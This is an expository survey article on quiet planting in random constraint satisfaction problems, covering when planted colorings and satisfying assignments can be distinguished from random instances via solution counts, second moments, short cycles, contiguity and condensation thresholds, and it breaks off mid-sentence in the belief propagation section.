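# Quiet planting: when instances with a hidden solution can be told apart from random ones

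## Planted and random instances, and what telling them apart means

Quiet planting is a way of building a random computational problem around a known solution so that it resembles one made with no solution in mind. To plant a solution is to choose it first and then draw the rest of the problem at random from everything consistent with it. The technique is studied in probability, statistical physics and complexity theory. It is useful for testing solving programs, which requires difficult problems that certainly have solutions, and for cryptography, which requires problems that are easy to make together with their solution but hard to solve without it. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009), in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, mention both uses. They also note that planting changes the distribution of the problems, and that researchers often expected this to make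 a planted solution easier to find than an ordinary one. Sometimes it does, but in other cases the change is so slight that no test, however slow, can reliably tell a planted problem from an ordinary one.

### Random constraint problems

A constraint satisfaction problem has n variables, each with a value from some finite set, and a list of constraints. Each constraint involves k of the variables and forbids some combinations of their values. An instance is one particular problem with all its constraints written out. A solution is an assignment that breaks no constraint, and Z is the number of solutions. Coja-Oghlan, Kapetanopoulos and Müller (2018) work in this general setting in *The replica symmetric phase of random constraint satisfaction problems*.

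In graph coloring, the variables are the vertices of a graph, the values are q colors, and each edge is a constraint that its two endpoints have different colors. In k-SAT, each variable is true or false, and each constraint is a clause, an "or" of k literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. A clause with three literals, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", fails under exactly one of the eight settings of its three variables.

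To study typical instances one draws them at random. The usual random graph on n vertices includes each possible edge independently with the same probability p, and p = c/n gives an average degree of about c. A close variant fixes the number of edges, m, and picks uniformly among all graphs with that many. A random k-SAT formula has αn clauses, each drawn uniformly from all possible ones. More constraints leave fewer solutions. Each edge rules out a fraction 1/q of all colorings, as Perkins (2024), in *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures*, points out, so the average number of colorings is close to qⁿ(1 − 1/q)ᵐ. For k-SAT with m clauses the average is 2ⁿ(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᵐ. With k = 3 this average falls below one at about 5.19 clauses per variable. Since Z is a whole number, the chance that it is at least one cannot exceed its average, so beyond that density almost every large random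 formula has no solution at all. (The true threshold lies somewhat lower.)

A clique is a set of vertices with an edge between every two of them. In the planted clique problem, we start with a random graph with edge probability 1/2, pick s of its vertices at random and add any missing edges among them. Here a candidate solution is a set of s vertices, and Z is the number of cliques of size s in the graph.

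### The null model and the planted model

The null model, Q, is the ordinary random distribution of instances. An instance from Q has no planted solution, though it may well have other solutions. To draw from the planted model, P, one chooses a candidate solution σ uniformly at random, then draws an instance from Q conditional on σ solving it. This is easy to do, since one can draw constraints one at a time and throw away those that σ violates, as Molloy and Restrepo (2018) note in *Frozen variables in random boolean constraint satisfaction problems*.

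Planting is useful to mathematicians partly because it is easy. Rassmann (2016), in *On the Number of Solutions in Random Hypergraph 2-Colouring*, studies problems in which each "edge" joins k vertices that must not all have the same color. To understand a typical coloring of a typical instance, one would ideally draw a random instance and then choose uniformly among its colorings. Nobody knows how to make that choice efficiently over most of the interesting range, and the best algorithms she cites work only up to a density about a factor of k below the point where colorings cease to exist. Planting avoids this difficulty by choosing the coloring first and then drawing an instance that it solves. The remaining question is how much the resulting pairs differ from pairs drawn in the original order.

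The difference has a simple formula. Suppose Q is uniform over T possible instances, there are N candidate solutions, and every candidate solves the same number M of instances. Planting produces an instance G by picking one of its Z(G) solutions, each with probability 1/N, and then picking G among the M instances that this solution solves. So

P(G) = Z(G) / (NM), while Q(G) = 1/T.

There are NM compatible pairs of instance and solution, spread over T instances, so the average of Z under Q is NM/T. Division gives

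L(G) = P(G) / Q(G) = Z(G) / E_Q[Z].

The likelihood ratio L is how many times more probable the instance is under P than under Q. An instance with twice as many solutions as another comes up twice as often in the planted model, and an instance with no solution never comes up. By the same calculation, given only G, each of its solutions is equally likely to be the planted one.

The formula also limits how well any test can do. The test with the smallest total error compares the likelihood ratio with one, which for planted instances means checking whether the number of solutions Z is above or below its mean. *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron* (2021) therefore remarks that proving the two models close amounts to proving that Z is typically not too far from its mean.

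All of this requires every candidate to solve equally many instances. In k-SAT this holds exactly, because every assignment violates exactly one of the 2ᵏ possible clauses on any k variables. It also holds for the planted clique, because every set of s vertices needs the same number of edges to form a clique. *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (2023) plants a solution in a problem with continuous constraints, where a solution is a list of n signs whose inner product with each of many random Gaussian vectors must stay close to zero. A Gaussian vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so every list of signs is equally likely to satisfy the constraints.

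Coloring fails the condition because the number of edges a coloring permits depends on the sizes of its color classes. Equal classes permit the most edges, and giving every vertex the same color permits none. In general, each solution σ of G contributes to L(G) in inverse proportion to the probability that σ solves a random instance, so unbalanced colorings count for more than balanced ones. One fix is to draw the pair (instance, solution) uniformly from all compatible pairs. This makes P(G) proportional to Z(G) by construction, but σ is no longer chosen uniformly. Another fix is to plant only colorings with equal classes and let Z count only those.

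For large sparse graphs, it is often enough to keep the model unchanged and check that the resulting distortion is small. The class sizes of a uniformly random coloring differ from n/q by order √n, which shifts the proportion of permissible edges by order 1/n. When the number of edges is proportional to n, this changes the coloring's weight by at most a constant factor. Molloy and Restrepo therefore say that planting selects instances with probability "roughly proportional" to their number of solutions. Both they and Coja-Oghlan and colleagues impose symmetry conditions on the constraints so that typical solutions are nearly balanced. One such condition is that balanced assignments are the most likely to satisfy a random constraint.

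### Every graph on four vertices

Graphs with four vertices and m edges are small enough to check by hand. If we draw a graph and a two-coloring uniformly from all compatible pairs, the probability P(G) of drawing the graph G is proportional to Z(G), the number of two-colorings compatible with it.

| Edges | Graphs | Graphs with a 2-coloring | Colorings of each such graph | Average Z under Q | L on colorable graphs | Total variation distance |
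|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.8 |

With two edges, every graph has exactly four colorings, so Z always equals its average and the planted and null models are the same. With three edges, 16 of the 20 graphs are trees, which have two colorings each. The other four are a triangle plus an isolated vertex and have no colorings. Each tree therefore has probability 1/16 under the planted model, compared with 1/20 under the null model. With four edges, only the three 4-cycles have colorings, so planting produces only these graphs.

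The last column gives the total variation distance between P and Q, which is half the sum of |P(G) − Q(G)| over all instances G. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0, when the models are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same instance. A test can mistake a random instance for a planted one or a planted instance for a random one, and the probabilities of these two errors add up to at least 1 minus the distance. For graphs with three edges, the rule "planted unless there is a triangle" classifies every planted graph correctly but misclassifies 80% of the random ones, and no rule has a smaller total error. With four edges, the same rule misclassifies 20% of the random graphs.

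How the pair is drawn matters even at this size. Suppose we first choose the coloring, uniformly among the 14 that use both colors, and then a compatible graph with three edges. A coloring that splits the vertices three to one allows only one such graph, the star around the odd vertex, while a two-two split allows four. Each star would then have probability 1/7 and each path 1/28, although stars and paths each have two colorings. The distance from the null model would rise from 0.2 to about 0.37, and it would no longer be zero with two edges. A careless planting method can thus leave traces that the number of solutions does not explain.

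### Detection, recovery and refutation

Detection means deciding whether a given instance came from P or Q. The strong form requires both error probabilities to go to zero as n grows, while a weaker form requires only a fixed improvement over guessing.

Recovery is the task of finding the planted solution or a good approximation to it. For colorings, where permuting the names of the colors changes nothing, Perkins describes a modest version that requires agreement with the planted coloring on slightly more than 1/q of the vertices, after the best renaming. He calls distinguishing the two models an even easier task than recovery. When random instances have no solutions, a recovery algorithm can be used to distinguish the models, because an output that satisfies every constraint proves that the instance is not a typical random one. When random instances have many solutions, finding one gives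 no evidence about whether the instance was planted. If G has Z(G) solutions and the condition above holds, no one can identify the planted one with probability better than 1/Z(G). For a four-vertex graph with two edges, this probability is 1/4.

Refutation is the task of certifying that an instance has no solution of a given kind. A refutation algorithm may fail to certify an instance, but every certificate it gives must be correct. Refutation is useful only at densities where random instances typically have no solutions. At those densities, an algorithm that certifies most instances from Q also detects planting, because it can never certify an instance from P. Refutation is therefore at least as hard as detection. The converse does not follow, because a detector, unlike a refutation algorithm, may be wrong about the rare random instance that has a solution.

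### How good a disguise can be

A planted solution is best hidden when the total variation distance between the planted and random distributions tends to zero, so that no test does noticeably better than guessing. Suppose a triangle, which is a clique of three vertices, is planted in a random graph on 1,000 vertices with edge probability 1/2. Before planting, the graph contains about 20.8 million triangles on average, with a standard deviation of about 88,000, or 0.4% of the average. The likelihood ratio is the number of triangles divided by this average, so it is almost always close to one, and the total variation distance is about 0.002.

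Contiguity is a weaker form of indistinguishability. Two models are contiguous if every event whose probability tends to zero under one of them also tends to zero under the other. An event that is almost certain in one model is then almost certain in the other, so no test is almost always right, though a test may still do better than chance. Sparse graphs with a planted 3-coloring are an example. In a large random graph of average degree 2, the number of triangles approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 4/3. Planting a 3-coloring lowers the mean to 1, because three randomly colored vertices all have different colors less often than they would if each pair differed independently. About 26% of the random graphs and 37% of the planted ones then have no triangle. Counting triangles therefore gives a small advantage over chance, which does not grow with the number of vertices. At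 low densities, little besides short cycles distinguishes the two models, because the ratio of the number of colorings Z to its average converges to a random limit that depends only on the numbers of short cycles, as Coja-Oghlan and colleagues proved.

A total variation distance below one is not enough for contiguity. Suppose a fifth of the random instances had no solution however large n became, the same fraction as for three edges on four vertices. Then the event "no solution" would have probability 0.2 in the random model and zero in the planted one, so the models would not be contiguous, even if the total variation distance between them were only 0.2.

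The word "quiet" originally had a weaker meaning than contiguity. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2009), in *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, call planting quiet when the planted and null models share every property that holds with all but exponentially small probability in either. Instances then contain the planted solution but keep the usual measurable properties of random ones. Under this definition, an event with probability 1/n in the planted model could still be common in the null model, and Rassmann reports that the need for exponentially small probabilities has caused difficulties in proofs. For her coloring problem, she proves a form of contiguity, which she calls silent planting, that carries results from planted instances to random ones.

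If random instances almost never have solutions, the planted and random distributions can be neither close nor contiguous, because an exhaustive search tells them apart. The test checks every candidate and answers "planted" if one of them works. It never misses a planted instance, and it is wrong about a random instance only when that instance happens to have a solution. For example, suppose the clique planted in the 1,000-vertex graph has 20 vertices instead of three. The random graph contains about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ cliques of that size on average, so the test almost never mistakes a random graph for a planted one. However, the search has to cover about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets of vertices. Checking all 5-colorings of just 100 vertices would take about 8 × 10⁶⁹ steps.

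That running time leaves room for a third grade of disguise, computationally quiet planting, in which a slow test succeeds but, on the available evidence, every efficient test fails. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Krzakala and Zdeborová found a candidate in graph coloring. Above the density at which random graphs stop being colorable, the only colorings of a planted graph are the planted one and its close variants. But up to an average degree of (q − 1)² for q colors, or 16 for five colors, none of the algorithms they tried could find a solution in polynomial time. Those were good algorithms for their day, but their failure does not prove that a better one is impossible. They also failed only at finding a coloring, and a test might still detect that one is hidden without finding it. Claims about this grade of disguise therefore depend on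 which algorithms researchers have tried or ruled out, whereas the other two grades depend only on the distribution of Z.

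## How the number of solutions decides whether planting shows

Without planting, one draws an instance from the null model Q and then chooses one of its solutions uniformly at random. Let U be the distribution of the resulting pair (instance, solution). Planting chooses the solution first and then an instance that it solves. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan (2008), in *Algorithmic Barriers from Phase Transitions*, compare the two procedures using a table with a row for every candidate solution and a column for every instance. An entry is 1 if the candidate solves the instance and 0 otherwise. Planting picks a random row and then a random 1 in that row, whereas sampling from U picks a random column and then a random 1 in that column. If the number of 1s is the same in every row and the same in every column, both procedures pick a uniformly random 1 from the whole table, so they produce the same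 distribution of pairs.

In symmetric problems the row totals are equal or nearly so. The column totals are the difficulty, because the number of 1s in a column is Z, the number of solutions of that instance. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan noticed that the column totals do not have to be equal if most are reasonably close to their average.

They also describe this geometrically, taking the height of an assignment to be the number of constraints it violates, so that solutions lie at height zero. One way to plant σ is to take a random instance and delete every constraint that σ violates, which creates a crater at σ. If the landscape already has exponentially many craters, and their number is predictable, one more makes little difference. At higher densities a typical assignment violates more constraints, so the crater needs a wide slope around it, which algorithms can follow down.

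The deletion also lowers the average degree. A random assignment of q colors violates a fraction 1/q of the edges, so a graph that starts with average degree c ends with about c(1 − 1/q). Counting edges would then be enough to tell it apart from random graphs of average degree c. A fair comparison uses random graphs of the lower degree, so from here on both models have the same number of constraints.

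### The planting trick

As in the derivation of L, let there be T instances and N candidates that solve M instances each. The planted model P gives each compatible pair (G, σ) the probability 1/(NM), while U gives it 1/(T·Z(G)). Since E_Q[Z] = NM/T,

U(G, σ) / P(G, σ) = E_Q[Z] / Z(G).

Now let A be any event concerning the pair, and let f(n) be a bound on how far ln Z usually falls below ln E_Q[Z]. On instances with Z ≥ exp(−f(n))·E_Q[Z], the ratio is at most exp(f(n)). All other instances, including those with no solution, go into a separate error term:

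U(A) ≤ exp(f(n))·P(A) + Q(Z < exp(−f(n))·E_Q[Z]).

If the last term tends to zero, then every event much rarer than exp(−f(n)) in the planted model is also rare for a uniformly chosen solution of a random instance. For example, if Z is at least a tenth of its average in 99% of instances, an event with probability 0.1% in the planted model has probability at most 2% under U.

The argument uses only a lower bound on Z. Markov's inequality already gives an upper bound, since it states that a nonnegative quantity exceeds t times its average with probability at most 1/t.

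For colorings, the rows of the table are only nearly equal. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan show that the ratio U/P is still at most a constant times E_Q[Z]/Z(G), and the rest of the proof is the same.

### The second moment method

The trick needs evidence that Z is usually not far below its average. The average alone provides none, because a few instances with enormous numbers of solutions could account for most of it. The usual remedy is to compute the average of Z² as well. By the Paley–Zygmund inequality, for any θ between 0 and 1,

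Q(Z > θ·E_Q[Z]) ≥ (1 − θ)² · E_Q[Z]² / E_Q[Z²].

If the ratio E_Q[Z²]/E_Q[Z]² stays below a constant C as n grows, Z exceeds half its average with probability at least 1/(4C). For two-colorings of graphs with four vertices and three edges, E_Q[Z] is 1.6 and E_Q[Z²] is 3.2, so the ratio is 1.25. With θ = 0, the inequality shows that at least 1/1.25 = 80% of these graphs are colorable, and the actual fraction is exactly 80%.

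The same ratio, E_Q[Z²]/E_Q[Z]², is also the factor by which planting increases the average number of solutions. Planting weights each instance by L = Z/E_Q[Z], so the average of Z is E_Q[Z²]/E_Q[Z] in the planted model, compared with E_Q[Z] in the null model. If the ratio is bounded, planting increases the average by at most a constant factor.

To compute E_Q[Z²] one counts pairs of solutions. Ayre, Coja-Oghlan and Greenhill (2015), in *Hypergraph coloring up to condensation*, set out the calculation for hypergraphs, whose edges join k vertices instead of two. For ordinary graphs it runs as follows. Given two balanced colorings σ and τ, let a_jl be the fraction of vertices with color j in σ and color l in τ. The number of pairs with a given overlap a grows like exp(n·H(a)), where H(a) = −Σ a_jl ln a_jl. A random edge is bichromatic in both colorings with probability 1 − 2/q + Σ a_jl². With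 cn/2 edges, the expected number of pairs of solutions with overlap a is therefore about exp(n·F(a)), where

F(a) = H(a) + (c/2)·ln(1 − 2/q + Σ a_jl²).

Two unrelated colorings have a flat overlap, with every entry equal to 1/q². Then F = 2·[ln q + (c/2)·ln(1 − 1/q)], which is twice the exponent of E_Q[Z]. The ratio E_Q[Z²]/E_Q[Z]² can stay bounded only if no other overlap gives a larger F, because even a slightly larger F makes the ratio grow exponentially.

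The two terms of F favor different overlaps. Unrelated pairs are the most numerous, which favors the flat overlap. Similar colorings are more likely to be solutions of the same graph, and this advantage grows with c. For hypergraphs, Ayre and colleagues show that F becomes larger for nearly identical colorings than for the flat overlap shortly before the condensation threshold, the density above which a few large clusters hold most solutions. Once this happens, exceptional hypergraphs whose colorings have very many near copies dominate the average of Z². To avoid this, one can count only some of the colorings, chosen so that the average count hardly changes while the average of its square drops.

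The second moment method only shows that Z is large with some fixed positive probability. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan raise that probability towards one by proving that the property "fewer than ξⁿ colorings" has a sharp threshold for every fixed ξ, meaning that its probability jumps from near 0 to near 1 over a very small range of densities as edges are added. If Z is large with positive probability at one density, it is therefore large with probability near one at any slightly lower density. Moving to the lower density weakens the estimate of Z by a factor of exp(o(n)), where o(n) is a function that grows more slowly than n. They therefore obtain the planting trick with f(n) = o(n) for average degrees up to (2 − ε)·q ln q, provided q is large enough for the given ε.

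### From exponentially rare events to contiguity

This proof does not show how slowly f grows, so to be safe, one has to show that an unwanted event has planted probability at most exp(−δn) for some constant δ. Many ordinary events in sparse random graphs are much more likely than that. Two triangles that share an edge have four vertices and five edges, so such a pair appears somewhere in the graph with probability of order n⁴·(1/n)⁵ = 1/n. The probability that some vertex has more than (ln n)² neighbors shrinks faster than any power of n, but far more slowly than exp(−δn).

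Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan handle some of these accidents by adding a side condition to their theorem. If almost all random graphs have some property, it is enough to show that the unwanted event is exponentially rare among the planted graphs with that property. They use the (ln n)² bound on the degrees as this property to prove that, above a certain density, nearly every vertex is frozen, meaning that its color cannot change unless a constant fraction of all vertices change too.

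A side condition of this kind concerns only the graph, so it does not help when the chance event also involves the coloring. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan show that, below a density of about q ln q, one can give any vertex any color by recoloring only o(n) others, with probability tending to one. They can reduce the number of recolored vertices to order log n, but only with a probability that stays above some positive constant.

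A better bound on Z removes the problem. Suppose that for every ε > 0 there is a constant δ > 0 such that Z ≥ δ·E_Q[Z] with probability at least 1 − ε, for all large n. The inequality behind the planting trick becomes

U(A) ≤ P(A)/δ + ε.

If P(A) tends to zero, however slowly, U(A) eventually falls below 2ε. Since ε was arbitrary, U(A) tends to zero too. This is one direction of contiguity, and it rules out a test that is almost always right. Such a test would answer "random" with probability tending to zero on planted instances (P) and to one on random instances (U), which contradicts contiguity.

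Conversely, if the second-moment ratio E_Q[L²] is bounded, any event A that is rare in random instances is also rare in planted ones. This is because the planted probability of A is the average under Q of L restricted to A, which is at most the square root of E_Q[L²]·Q(A) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Planting shows if Z is typically far below its average. The planted probability of an instance is L times its random probability, so the event L ≤ t has planted probability at most t. If a random instance usually has fewer than exp(−δn)·E_Q[Z] solutions, a planted one has that few with probability at most exp(−δn), so a test that counts solutions is almost always right. The same argument works with any factor that tends to zero in place of exp(−δn).

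The sharp-threshold argument does not settle which of these cases holds. In *Planting colourings silently*, Bapst, Coja-Oghlan and Efthymiou (2014) point out that the argument is consistent with Z being about three times its average in a third of all graphs and smaller than its average by a factor of exp(n^0.99) in the rest. The planted model would then produce almost only graphs from the first group, and counting colorings would correctly identify nearly all planted graphs and two thirds of the random ones. To rule this out, they had to find the source of the variation in Z.

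### What planting does to short cycles

Their answer is that it comes from short cycles. To see how these enter, consider first the number of cycles of length i in a random graph of average degree c. There are about nⁱ ways to choose i distinct vertices in order, and the i edges that join them in a ring are all present with probability about (c/n)ⁱ. Each cycle appears 2i times in this count, because one can start at any of its vertices and go round in either direction. The mean number of cycles is therefore

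λ_i = cⁱ/(2i).

In a planted graph, the same number of edges falls on only a fraction 1 − 1/q of the pairs of vertices, so each permitted edge is more likely by a factor q/(q − 1). But the cycle can occur only if neighboring vertices on it have different colors. Let T_i be the number of such colorings of a cycle of i vertices. Coloring the vertices one after another, always avoiding the previous color, gives q(q − 1)ⁱ⁻¹ sequences. If the last color differs from the first, the sequence is a valid coloring of the cycle. If the two are the same, dropping the last vertex leaves a valid coloring of a cycle of i − 1 vertices. So T_i + T_{i−1} = q(q − 1)ⁱ⁻¹, which gives T_i = (q − 1)ⁱ + (−1)ⁱ(q − 1).

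A random coloring is valid on the ring with probability T_i/qⁱ. Multiplying this by (q/(q − 1))ⁱ for the more likely edges gives T_i/(q − 1)ⁱ, so planting multiplies the mean number of cycles by 1 + δ_i, where

δ_i = (q − 1)·(−1/(q − 1))ⁱ.

Planting makes odd cycles rarer and even cycles more common, and both effects shrink rapidly as the cycles get longer. The table gives the figures for three colors. Its last two columns show λ_i·δ_i², the squared difference between the two means divided by the variance in the null model.

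| Cycle length | Mean in random graphs, c = 3 | Mean in planted graphs, c = 3 | λ_i·δ_i² at c = 3 | λ_i·δ_i² at c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.375 | 0.281 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 0.158 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 0.095 | 1.22 |
| 6 | 60.8 | 62.6 | 0.059 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 2,952 | 2,958 | 0.011 | 1.86 |

At c = 3, the best rule based on triangles alone is to answer "planted" when the graph has three or fewer triangles. This rule is correct for about 56% of planted graphs and 66% of random ones, or about 61% overall when there are equal numbers of each. As at average degree 2, its accuracy does not improve with more vertices.

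To use all lengths together, we can add up the deviations C_i − λ_i of the cycle counts C_i from their random means, each weighted by δ_i. In random graphs this total has mean 0 and variance s, where s is the sum of λ_i·δ_i² over the lengths used. In planted graphs it has mean s and a variance close to s. The two models are thus about √s standard deviations apart. Substituting the formulas for λ_i and δ_i gives

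λ_i·δ_i² = ((q − 1)²/(2i))·(c/(q − 1)²)ⁱ.

For c < (q − 1)², these terms shrink geometrically and the sum converges. With three colors and c = 3, the sum over all lengths is 0.71, which gives a separation of only 0.84 standard deviations. For c > (q − 1)², the terms eventually grow and the sum diverges. At c = 5, cycles of length 3 to 10 give s ≈ 11.4, or 3.4 standard deviations, and longer cycles add more. A test that lets the maximum cycle length increase slowly with n is then almost always right. It is also efficient, since the very short cycles of a sparse graph can be listed quickly.

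The density (q − 1)² is the Kesten–Stigum threshold for coloring. No contiguity theorem can extend beyond it, so condensation cannot come later, and Coja-Oghlan and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for symmetric problems in general. (Bapst and colleagues state that the sum converges at every density. By their own formulas it does so only below (q − 1)², but all the densities in their theorems lie below that value.)

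### Small subgraph conditioning

A convergent sum shows that short cycles do not reveal the planted coloring, but other features of the graph might. Small subgraph conditioning is a method for proving that they do not. Robinson and Wormald developed it to show that random regular graphs have Hamilton cycles, which pass through every vertex once.

Rassmann explains the idea by splitting the variance of Z into two parts, based on the numbers of cycles up to some length. The first part is the variation in the conditional average of Z as the cycle counts change, and the second is the variation in Z that remains when those counts are fixed. Rassmann aims to show that the second part becomes negligible as first n and then the maximum cycle length grow.

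The conditional average follows from the planted cycle counts by Bayes' rule. If a graph has x_i cycles of length i, the average number of colorings of such graphs differs from E_Q[Z] by the factor

∏ (1 + δ_i)^(x_i)·exp(−λ_i·δ_i).

Each factor in this product is the likelihood ratio between a Poisson variable with mean λ_i(1 + δ_i) and one with mean λ_i. With three colors and c = 3, the triangle factor is 3.08·(3/4)^x for a graph with x triangles. Each triangle therefore reduces the expected number of colorings by a quarter, the same fraction by which planting reduces the expected number of triangles.

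The mean of the square of this product, when the x_i are independent Poisson variables with means λ_i, is exp(Σ λ_i·δ_i²). This is the second-moment ratio one would find if cycles were the only source of variation. The theorem behind the method accordingly has four conditions:

- the cycle counts tend to independent Poisson variables;
- the conditional averages of Z follow the product formula;
- the sum of λ_i·δ_i² converges;
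- the ratio E_Q[Z²]/E_Q[Z]² is no larger in the limit than exp(Σ λ_i·δ_i²).

When all four conditions hold, no variance is left unexplained, and Z/E_Q[Z] converges in distribution to the product above. The last condition takes the most work because it requires the exact limit of the ratio, not just a bound.

Bapst and colleagues verify these conditions for colorings whose classes are very nearly equal in size, then show that restricting to these colorings loses almost nothing. They conclude that the difference between ln Z and ln E_Q[Z] stays bounded, in the sense that for any function of n that tends to infinity, however slowly, the probability that the difference exceeds it tends to zero. Fluctuations of order √n would have been a natural guess, because ln Z is proportional to n and the size of the largest connected component fluctuates by about √n even when the number of edges is fixed.

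However, the total variation distance does not tend to zero for any number of colors q ≥ 3 at any positive average degree, so a planted coloring always leaves some statistical trace. For any fixed number t, a sparse random graph has t isolated triangles with a probability that stays positive as n grows, and each triangle multiplies the expected number of colorings by 1 − 1/(q − 1)². Z therefore has a fixed chance of being well below its average.

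### Where contiguity holds

The table below lists the published theorems, which cover different problems and densities. "One direction" means that events rare in the planted model are also rare for a random solution of a random instance, which rules out an almost perfect test. The hypergraph theorems include Ayre and Greenhill (2019), *Rigid colourings of hypergraphs and contiguity*, which adapts the graph argument to edges of k vertices. q₀ is an unspecified large constant.

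| Theorem | Problem | Densities covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bapst and colleagues | q-coloring of graphs | c ≤ 2(q − 1)·ln(q − 1) for q ≥ 3; all c below condensation for q ≥ q₀ | One direction |
| Rassmann | 2-coloring of hypergraphs, k ≥ 3 | up to 2ᵏ⁻¹·ln 2 − 2 edges per vertex | One direction |
| Ayre and Greenhill | q-coloring of hypergraphs, k ≥ 3 | below (qᵏ⁻¹ − 1)·ln q edges per vertex for q ≥ 3; up to a gap below condensation that vanishes for large q, for q ≥ q₀ | One direction |
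| Coja-Oghlan and colleagues | Symmetric problems, including all of the above | every density below condensation | Both directions |

For coloring graphs with q colors, the condensation threshold is (2q − 1)·ln q − 2 ln 2, plus an error that goes to zero as q grows. With ten colors this formula gives about 42.4, while the range that Bapst and colleagues cover for every q ends at 39.6. For 2-coloring hypergraphs with large k, Rassmann's range ends about 1.4 edges per vertex below the density at which colorings are predicted to disappear.

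The range that Ayre and Greenhill give for small q needs some caution. For three colors and edges of three vertices, it extends to 8 ln 3 ≈ 8.79 edges per vertex. In the hypergraph version of F, the number of edges per vertex replaces c/2, and the probability that a random edge is bichromatic in both colorings is 1 − 2q¹⁻ᵏ + Σ a_jlᵏ. At 8.79 edges per vertex, the flat overlap gives F ≈ 0.127, but two balanced colorings that agree on 92% of the vertices, with their differences spread evenly, give 0.151. A second moment calculation that counts all balanced colorings therefore fails before the end of the stated range. This does not show that contiguity fails there, but the theorem of Coja-Oghlan and colleagues is safer to rely on in this case.

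That theorem also shows why condensation is the natural limit. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues define the condensation threshold as the density up to which the n-th root of Z converges to the same value as the n-th root of its average. For graph coloring that value is q(1 − 1/q)^(c/2). They prove that below the threshold contiguity holds in both directions, for instances alone and for instances together with their solutions. Above it, under one further technical condition, Z is exponentially smaller than its average in all but an exponentially small fraction of instances, and there is a test that is almost always right. In Perkins's summary, the condensation threshold coincides with the information-theoretic threshold, the density at which detection becomes possible with unlimited time.

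The conditions for contiguity concern only a single random constraint, so they are fairly easy to check:

- No constraint favors any value of one variable when the others are random.
- Balanced assignments are the most likely to satisfy a random constraint.
- Among pairs of balanced assignments, unrelated ones are the least likely to satisfy the same random constraint.
- An instance whose constraints form just one cycle always has a solution.

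The last condition excludes 2-coloring of ordinary graphs. With q = 2, the factor 1 + δ_i is zero for every odd i, so planted graphs contain no odd cycles. Random graphs of low density contain one with a probability that tends to neither zero nor one, so contiguity fails. Coloring with any other combination of q ≥ 2 colors and edges of k ≥ 2 vertices satisfies all the conditions. Not-all-equal satisfiability with k ≥ 3, in which every clause must contain both a true and a false literal, also satisfies them. Ordinary k-SAT violates the first condition, and its number of solutions fluctuates by factors of order exp(√n).

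The exact formula for the condensation threshold involves an optimization over probability distributions and is hard to evaluate for a given q and k. In the example of three colors and average degree c = 3, the range that Bapst and colleagues cover ends at 4 ln 2 ≈ 2.77, so contiguity depends on the later theorem and on condensation occurring above 3. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues report a conjecture that the Kesten–Stigum bound is tight for three colors, which would put condensation at 4. For five colors the two thresholds differ, and between them cycle counts carry only a bounded signal, but a test that counts solutions still succeeds.

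Mathematicians use contiguity mainly to study solutions that they cannot sample. For example, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues show that below the condensation threshold, the colors near a typical vertex look like a uniformly random coloring of its neighborhood, which is almost always a tree. The rest of the graph has no noticeable influence. *Local geometry of NAE-SAT solutions in the condensation regime* (Sly and Sohn, 2023) determines the local distribution of solutions above the threshold, for a version of not-all-equal satisfiability in which every variable appears equally often. Above the threshold in this problem, distant variables remain correlated, and the values around a typical variable no longer follow the simple rule that the planted model would give.

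The test that works just above condensation relies on counting solutions, which takes exponential time in general, so it has little practical use. For graph coloring, short cycles provide an efficient test above the Kesten–Stigum threshold. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues leave open whether efficient detection is possible above the corresponding threshold in every symmetric problem. They also leave open whether it is possible between condensation and that threshold for any problem that is NP-hard in the worst case.

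## Planted colorings of sparse random graphs, from low to high density

For five colors, condensation occurs at an average degree of about 13.23, while the efficient test based on short cycles works only above 16. Krzakala and Zdeborová used the cavity method to work out what happens to a planted coloring below, between and above these two densities. Physicists developed this method for glasses, and it is used to calculate typical properties of large random systems. It does not provide a proof, but its predictions for coloring agree with the known rigorous bounds.

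The natural way to plant a coloring is to color the n vertices at random and then place edges at random between vertices of different colors until the average degree is c. As in an ordinary random graph, the number of neighbors of a vertex then follows a Poisson distribution with mean c, and the surroundings of a typical vertex form a tree.

### Belief propagation and its uniform fixed point

Belief propagation is an algorithm that estimates how likely each vertex is to have each color, averaged over all colorings of the graph. It passes messages along the edges. The message ψ_s^{i→j} is the estimated probability that vertex i has color s when the edge between i and j is absent. Vertex i can take color s only if none of its other neighbors has that color, which gives the update rule

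ψ_s^{i→j} ∝ ∏_k (1 − ψ_s^{k→i}).

The product runs over all neighbors k of i except j, and the q values are scaled to add up to one. One starts from arbitrary messages and repeats the update until the messages reach a fixed point. The result is exact on a tree and a good approximation on a sparse random graph as long as distant vertices have little influence on each other, because the rule treats the neighbors of i as independent once i is removed.

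Setting every message to 1/q always gives a fixed point, because all colors then get the same product and the update changes nothing. The number of colorings calculated from this fixed point has the same exponent as the average E_Q[Z]. It exists in both planted and random graphs and contains no information about any particular coloring.

Whether the algorithm ends up there depends on what happens to a small bias. With five colors, a vertex k whose planted color is red might send i a message that gives red a probability of 0.24 instead of 0.2, and the other four colors 0.19 each. If all other messages to i are uniform, the rule gives red a probability of 0.76/4 = 0.19 at vertex i and each other color 0.81/4 = 0.2025. The planted color of i is one of those other colors, since i is adjacent to k. The bias of 0.04 towards the planted color of k has become a bias of 0.0025 towards the planted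 color of i, which is 16 times smaller.

In general the bias shrinks by a factor of (q − 1)². One factor of q − 1 arises because the bias at k is spread over the q − 1 colors that i might have, and the other comes from the update rule. But i receives messages from c other neighbors on average, and their small biases add up. Each round therefore multiplies the average bias by

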